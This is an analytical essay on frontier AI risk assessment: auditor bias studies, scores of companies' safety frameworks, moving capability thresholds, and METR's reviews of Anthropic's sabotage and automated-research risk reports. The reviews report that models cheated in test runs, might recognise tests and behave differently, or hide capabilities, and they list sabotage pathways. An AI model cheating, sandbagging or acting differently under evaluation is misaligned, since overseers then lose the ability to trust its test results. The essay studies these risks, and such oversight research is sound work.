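A later paper by the same researchers, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), found an exception. People became more cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, rather than as a disaster that did not happen. The way a near miss is described can therefore affect how cautious people are afterwards.

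Suppose a user of the imaginary company's model gets past its safeguards, obtains part of a dangerous procedure, and then gives up. A report could describe this as an incident that caused no harm, or as one in which harm was avoided only because the user gave up. Based on the experiments, we would expect executives to ask for more safeguards after reading the second description. The difficulty is probably greater in practice than in the experiments, because participants were told clearly how close the failure had been. A company may never find out that a user nearly succeeded, or why that user stopped.

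### Experts who know who hired them

A company can bring in outsiders to escape its own habits, but outsiders may favour whoever hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from their case files, using two standard tools for estimating the risk of further crimes. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

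Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires considerable judgement, than on a tool that mainly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

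In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already tend to agree with them. Random assignment ruled out that explanation for the gap, so the gap came from the experts' belief about whose side they were on. Not every expert leaned this way, but the average effect is troubling because they were trained and used standard methods.

An outside reviewer paid by an AI company might interpret "substantial" slightly in the company's favor and sincerely believe that this is the natural reading. Detailed scoring criteria should reduce this bias, though they could also omit the most important concern. In court, a judge can compare reports from experts on opposing sides, a protection that reviews for AI companies usually lack. But a trial is openly a contest, and an expert witness may feel more loyalty to a client than a reviewer who wants the public to believe their findings.

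### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid reviewers comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year field experiment on factories, run with the pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

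The plants chose the auditors and paid them. The rules required the board to recertify audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But everyone involved told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about $480 on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement, so its review of them was mostly a formality.

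The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the ordinary system and put 233, chosen at random, into a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
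- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had independent engineers recheck plants in the ordinary system, so they could compare the engineers' findings with the auditors' reports.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
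|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of all readings that auditors reported as legal and the share that back-checks found legal | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

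In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, back-checks found 44% of readings above the limit, so auditors must have reported at least 65% of those violations as legal. A report of compliance was therefore weak evidence that a plant complied. Auditors also reported too few very clean readings, presumably because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

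The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same audit firm often worked in both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for anyone who wants better reviews from existing reviewers. But readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that the reformed audits were not perfect.

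About six months after the last audits, average pollution levels were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.4, and capping extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with little sign of change in air pollution.

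The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The board's penalties explain this fairly well. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. If the board had ignored every report, better auditing might not have made the water any cleaner.

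The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The changes probably also depend on one another. A higher fee without checks could just be extra profit, and checks may achieve little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

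A related experiment suggests that more scrutiny alone would have done less. The same four economists arranged for the board to inspect some plants more often, and reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly. They attributed this partly to the random choice of plants for the extra inspections. Inspectors who chose for themselves could concentrate on the worst polluters.

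No comparable experiment seems to have been done in another industry, but studies of credit ratings support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite one that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. These studies are relevant to AI because a credit rating, like a safety review, is a judgement about the future rather than a measurement of current emissions.

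The Gujarat results predict that reviewers picked and paid by a frontier AI company will conclude too often that a model falls just short of a threshold. An outsider could look for this pattern but would struggle to interpret it. In Gujarat, readings just below the limit might have meant that plants were controlling their pollution to meet it. The researchers could rule this out only because they had the back-checks. They also had hundreds of plants to examine, while frontier AI companies release a few major models a year.

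The comparison with AI companies fails in several other ways. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do similar work. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and a randomly chosen reviewer might need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about each company. They also note that reputation may restrain auditors better when there are few of them, but they do not think it is enough, given the recent record of American financial auditing and credit rating.

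The back-check is the hardest part to copy, because nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe the way an engineer can measure the same chimney again. But a second team could repeat much of the work behind that estimate. At the imaginary company, the team could run the trial with new volunteers, have different experts grade the original plans without knowing which group wrote them, or try to get past the same safeguards. If the company didn't know in advance which parts would be repeated, its staff and its paid reviewer would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

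## What the companies' published safety policies show

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework, though they can rarely repeat its tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture, because their frameworks had almost nothing about keeping staff alert to risk in their daily work. The scores are based on what the companies wrote, which may differ a good deal from what they do.

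### Scores for twelve frameworks

The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria in four groups of equal weight, and gave each company a mark from 0 to 100% on every criterion. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 75% for a substantial one with minor gaps. "We will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher marked three groups, another marked the fourth, governance, and two more checked all 780 marks for consistency. They published a reason for each mark, so a company that disputes one can see which passage they relied on.

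| | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
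| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best passage on each subject from the twelve real ones. It would score three times the median, so many of the low marks probably reflect the companies' choices rather than the limits of current knowledge. Governance is the clearest example. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, which AI companies could copy, yet seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Even the imaginary company would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

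A low score does not by itself show that a company's risk assessment is ritual. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they think low marks may be natural in a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the company that came third, G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

### What a score for writing misses

Nvidia scored highest on risk culture, at 75%, for writing that it builds risk awareness into engineers' daily work and holds regular safety drills. xAI scored 50%, partly for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A company whose staff argued about risks every day would score 0% if its framework never mentioned this.

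Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can be too low or too high, because some companies do more than they publish and others do less than they promise. They marked whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well for a clear threshold even if it was set too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on what the scorers read. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and reports on particular models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

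xAI's framework of August 2025 contained the sort of precise limit that reviewers ask for. It ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks these policies. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. It later released another model that scored 49%. A single score just inside a limit proves little, as the Gujarat study showed, but the first release shows that a numerical limit has no effect if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers.

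A framework also can't show whether the people it depends on are still in their jobs. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone who scored only the published framework would have given OpenAI the same score whether or not the team still existed.

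The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced five times. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now commits Anthropic to letting external reviewers of its risk reports publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, apart from confidential information. This would presumably score higher, though the policy requires such reviews only in narrow circumstances.

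### Time to test

Frameworks usually give more detail about how often a company tests than about how long testers have. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step. Leaving these out may understate what the model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

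The disclosure is a good sign because the missing techniques weakened the company's own case. But Anthropic responded to the late round of testing by relaxing the rule, which would also suit a company that simply wanted less testing. The 2024 commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out a more general problem. Testing before a release delays it, which gives companies a reason to rush. Testing afterwards removes that pressure but exposes the public to the model before anyone knows the result.

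Google's release of an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish even which model a company has tested. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had the new model for a week while the only published evaluation covered its predecessor.

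Anthropic has tried to reduce the time pressure on its risk reports. Since July 2026, each report has described the company as it stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the writers no longer have to fit in last-minute changes. Anthropic says it aims to make these reports more thorough than system cards, which still have to be ready by a launch date.

### Ratings that nobody can mark afterwards

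*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and notes that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. In a foreword, India's technology minister writes that the world's risk frameworks are immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

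Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on measurable capability thresholds. Most used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. A few companies put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

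Anthropic says on its website that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the rating it raised in August 2026 went from "very low" to "low". Nobody can work out later whether such a rating was right, because a low risk is compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening. One reader may also take "low" to mean one chance in a thousand, and another one in twenty. Over fourteen reports, the first reading implies about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second about 51%.

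A number would at least commit the company to one of these readings. *Responsible Scaling*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested that companies tie their thresholds to yearly probabilities. In one example, a model would reach the higher of two levels if its risk before any safeguards exceeded 0.01% a year.

Even a numerical forecast is hard to check when the event is so rare, so companies would learn more by also forecasting smaller events that happen often. The imaginary biology team could state a 10% chance that somebody will get past the model's safeguards within 90 days. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If nobody got past the safeguards, the team would score 0.01, and if somebody did,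 it would score 0.81. A team that always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. After thirty or so forecasts, a reader would have a fair idea of how much to trust the team's judgement, which the same number of "low" ratings would not provide.

### Confidence that the frameworks imply

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they think the frameworks have a more basic problem than missing numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published the essay as a statement of the writers' own views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. People who have to cross one should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those they can't detect yet. In five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, they found attempts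 at the first, a few at the second and almost none at the third.

To show the overconfidence, they added qualifiers that the companies had left out. Anthropic had written that one of its standards of protection "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they inserted "we believe". Google DeepMind had described its response to models that "pose" risks of severe harm, and they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". The additions matter because a test can show only that a model has at least a certain level of capability. Users may later get more out of it, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. A company could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still put weak safeguards on a dangerous model, because its tests missed the danger.

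Their most convincing example concerns persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no threat left out of its evaluations carried substantial risk. To keep that promise, it needed grounds for thinking the risk from persuasion was small, which a lack of understanding does not provide. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap across the industry, with no company scoring above 10% for plans to look for new kinds of risk.

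Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a probability for every source of catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of, even if the number is a guess. Clarke's work on fantasy documents suggests an objection, since readers could easily mistake a guess about unknown dangers for a measurement. But a company could label the figure as a guess and explain it, which would give critics something definite to dispute.

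Collman and colleagues' account of motive is weaker. They say companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. This may be true, but companies that didn't know how to produce the numbers would write the same frameworks. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with our current understanding, so they would find almost any reassuring estimate overconfident.

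### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic printed the old and new versions of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released shortly before Mythos 5.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people to make and use a weapon | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit |
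| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Damage the weapon could do | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

In the system card, Anthropic calls the change a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the change weakens the policy because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. This seems right about the kind of help a model must provide. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing any specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. However, the new threshold is not strictly harder to reach, because it requires less damage. A model that replaced a specialist in making a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold.

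Anthropic also said that its past arguments for why a model fell short of the old threshold would work for the new one. A company that had merely made its threshold harder to reach could say the same, so this statement doesn't show whether a model that falls short of the new threshold would have crossed the old one. That question matters most for Mythos 5, because Anthropic found it a much harder case than its predecessors.

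Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, to two years' progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind models by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors offset this and overall progress stayed steady, because such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The argument is coherent, but the company had written in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold can also make an outside review compulsory.

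Google DeepMind made comparable changes between the February and September 2025 versions of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it had replaced "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one. The September version also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The order of events at xAI looks worse. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them.

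A company can also change a threshold's effect without editing its text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

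OpenAI acted differently six months later. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach a higher level, "Critical". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework at the time and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards, although it could have redefined the level before Astra reached it. The extra computing is a real expense for OpenAI, even if a "Critical" rating is also good advertising for the model's abilities.

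### Learning, or moving the line

Companies may have an innocent reason for revising thresholds just as models approach them. While models are weak, nobody needs to know exactly what "significantly help" means. Once a model comes close to a threshold, specialists have to apply the wording to real results, and they may find that it is vague or describes the wrong danger. A company that kept a bad threshold would be following its policy's wording at the expense of the policy's purpose.

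The less innocent explanation is that a threshold starts to constrain the company at the same moment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and published its reasons at length. Reporting that a model has crossed a threshold is now less likely to stop the company, which may make it easier for staff to do so but also makes their report less consequential.

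Anthropic's changelog shows that the company has both loosened and tightened its safety policy. It has lengthened the interval between tests and, in May 2025, stopped requiring its security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. But it has also added thresholds for automated research and for help to state weapons programmes, and given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. If Anthropic were changing the policy only to suit its products, nearly all the changes should loosen it. The mixed record fits learning somewhat better, although a threshold loosened just before a launch should count for more than one added years before any model could reach it.

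A changelog normally records what changed and the company's stated reason. To separate the two explanations, an outsider would also need to know:

- when somebody first proposed the new wording, and what the company then knew about the next model's results;
- which evidence or expert advice showed that the old wording was wrong;
- which stricter wordings the company considered, and why it rejected them;
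- how the next few models fare under both the old wording and the new.

The last item is the hardest to fake and probably takes the least work to provide. Suppose the imaginary company decides, a week before its launch, that "substantial" help means a plan good enough to work without corrections. The biology team could grade the volunteers' plans under both the old and new interpretations. If the launch can go ahead on time only under the new interpretation, the executives should have to explain in writing what was wrong with the old one and why nobody noticed until that week.

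## What reviewers found when they checked the risk reports

Regrading the biology team's plans requires seeing them, and companies seldom publish that kind of evidence. Since 2025, however, Anthropic has shown a few reviewers the unredacted text of some risk reports and part of the evidence behind them. The main outside reviewer has been METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In every review, METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but found significant weaknesses in the argument.

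### The pilot report

Anthropic published its pilot report on 28 October 2025, together with two reviews. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not completely negligible for Claude Opus 4. The lead author, Bowman (2025), explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report isn't called a safety case partly because, in related fields, the term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have yet. Anthropic (2025) also did not put a number on the risk, because it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough for its staff to agree on one.

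The team had planned to make three separate arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would notice an attempt in time. According to Bowman, none of them quite worked. Models can already do some alarming things if nobody is watching, the team could not rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no frontier company had all the infrastructure needed to notice an attempt in time. So the team listed nine pathways to a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, and gathered evidence on each. This took about six months and involved hundreds of people. The team learned that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. Both this discovery and the abandoned plan suggest genuine inquiry.

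Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which had access to the same information as Bowman and colleagues. The team checked the facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements but chose to publish anyway.

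For its outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm each assumption that its assessment would depend on. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. People who study a model's intentions rely on this text, but it is less reliable if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

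This episode is the clearest example in these reviews of an outside question changing what Anthropic believed about its own model. The company's first answer was probably a mistake rather than a deception, since it found the contrary evidence once it looked. A reviewer who had only checked the draft for consistency would have missed the error.

METR sorts its objections by severity. A "critical" issue would probably change the report's main conclusion, a "significant" one casts real doubt on a claim without changing the conclusion, and a "minor" one does neither. An early version of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review has 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR has not yet called any issue critical.

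Two of METR's remaining objections concern how much Anthropic's evidence proves. Anthropic had cited exercises in which auditors found faults that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was unsurprising and showed little about whether the auditors would find a subtle one. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify its critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. The head of the imaginary biology team could ask her executives nearly the same question before the trial.

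### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's second sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026. METR received a draft on 11 February, sent comments two weeks later and received a revised version on 3 March. It reviewed both versions separately, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the draft because it covers the report as METR first received it. Separate reviews are useful because someone who reads only the final one sees an argument that the reviewers have already helped to repair, and may overestimate how well the company argues on its own.

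METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant issues and six minor ones that the revisions resolved. In the first version, Anthropic had argued mainly that one stage of training, reinforcement learning, was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals. METR pointed out that other stages might also do so. Anthropic had also failed to state clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, and METR wanted claims that a test could in principle refute.

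METR's two main objections remained after the revision. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying closely enough whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had also found some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, though METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way. The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence, mostly from a small staff survey, for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

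Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. Both adjustments seem right, because even an error that exaggerates a model's danger is evidence about how carefully the company checks its work.

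METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It also recommended that Anthropic set aside some assessment methods that nobody may use while improving a model. Otherwise, a model may get better at the tests without getting better in general.

### A survey of sixteen employees

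Anthropic's February *Risk Report* also has a section on the danger that a model might automate research, including research into dangerous technologies. The argument has four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 is not close to replacing an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early warning for other fields, so the model cannot automate those either.
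4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

The first step depended mainly on Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on most of the company's automated autonomy tests. Those tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the survey in more detail than any other evidence.

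The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand, so even if all sixteen employees had chosen it, the result could not have supported the phrase "very low". METR treated the small sample as a minor issue and the choice of answers as a significant one. This seems right, because surveying more employees with the same options would still not have shown how far below 50% their estimates were.

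Only eleven ticked it at first. Three employees thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered whether it met the threshold Anthropic meant. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) described the result as a miscount because Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

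The choice of whom to contact matters more than the one missing answer out of sixteen. If employees misread the question, some probably did so in each direction, and a few of the eleven reassuring answers may have been mistakes too. Anthropic questioned only the five who gave worrying answers, so it could correct errors in only one direction. A team that reruns a trial only when the model fails has the same problem. METR called the follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. This may be a little generous, because the follow-up reduced the worrying answers from five to none in the survey the argument chiefly relied on. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by asking all sixteen to explain their answers to a colleague who did not know what they had ticked.

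The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of capability and safeguards, and employees read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The table with the key question was about abilities of a human researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people the purpose of a survey, but thought the framing might lead them to understate what the model could do. Tetlock and colleagues found that participants shifted towards the views of an audience whose views they knew, which is a reason to take METR's concern seriously.

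METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately even when the questions are neutral. It had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster, when the tools had slowed them down. The trial suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff could also be far from the truth, though it gives no reason to think the staff underrated AI, since the programmers overrated it.

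The later steps of the argument had problems that no survey could fix. If a model did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people decided only what to study, it would not have fully automated AI research. But it could still speed up progress enormously, and so increase the danger that Anthropic was assessing. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It thought AI research probably would be an early warning for other fields, but Anthropic had asserted this without arguing for it. METR did not examine the claim deeply, because it lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons.

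### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, although it called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Anthropic privately supplied more, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. This helped, but METR still needed outside evidence. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had largely automated a dangerous field of science.

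The absence of such reports is better evidence here than it would be for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack would have kept quiet. Many thousands of people were trying to get the model to do research for them, and anyone who had automated a whole field would have had good reasons to announce it.

However, this evidence was not available in February, when Anthropic published its conclusion. Opus 4.6 turned out to be about as limited as Anthropic had said, but readers at the time had little more than the survey to go on. The public gets no experience with a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so the company's own evidence has to be sufficient. METR did not think it was for Opus 4.6. METR's review also left out Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because the section under review contained no claims about that model.

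METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one employee had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since omitting it made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. In a second version of its review, which assumed both corrections, METR counted four significant issues instead of five and three minor ones instead of four. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate, but they don't make the survey more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

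| | Pilot report | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of METR's official review | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Significant issues | 6, then 3 after revisions | 2 removed after revisions | 5, then 4 after expected corrections |
| Minor issues | 17, then 9 | 6 removed | 4, then 3 |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, with less confidence if the model had not been in public use | Agreed, but only because of outside evidence |
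| Anthropic's power over publication | Could check for confidential information | Could redact or veto | Could redact or veto |

The counts are a rough guide at best, because METR decides what to list as a separate issue and because one weak survey can undermine an argument more than a dozen vague sentences can.

### A review by Claude

Anthropic had an instance of its own model Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 report, and published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It began its review by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude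 models."

Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful to the record, and made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, although the mechanism had failed repeatedly and some test material had leaked in.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

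Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report without doing so.

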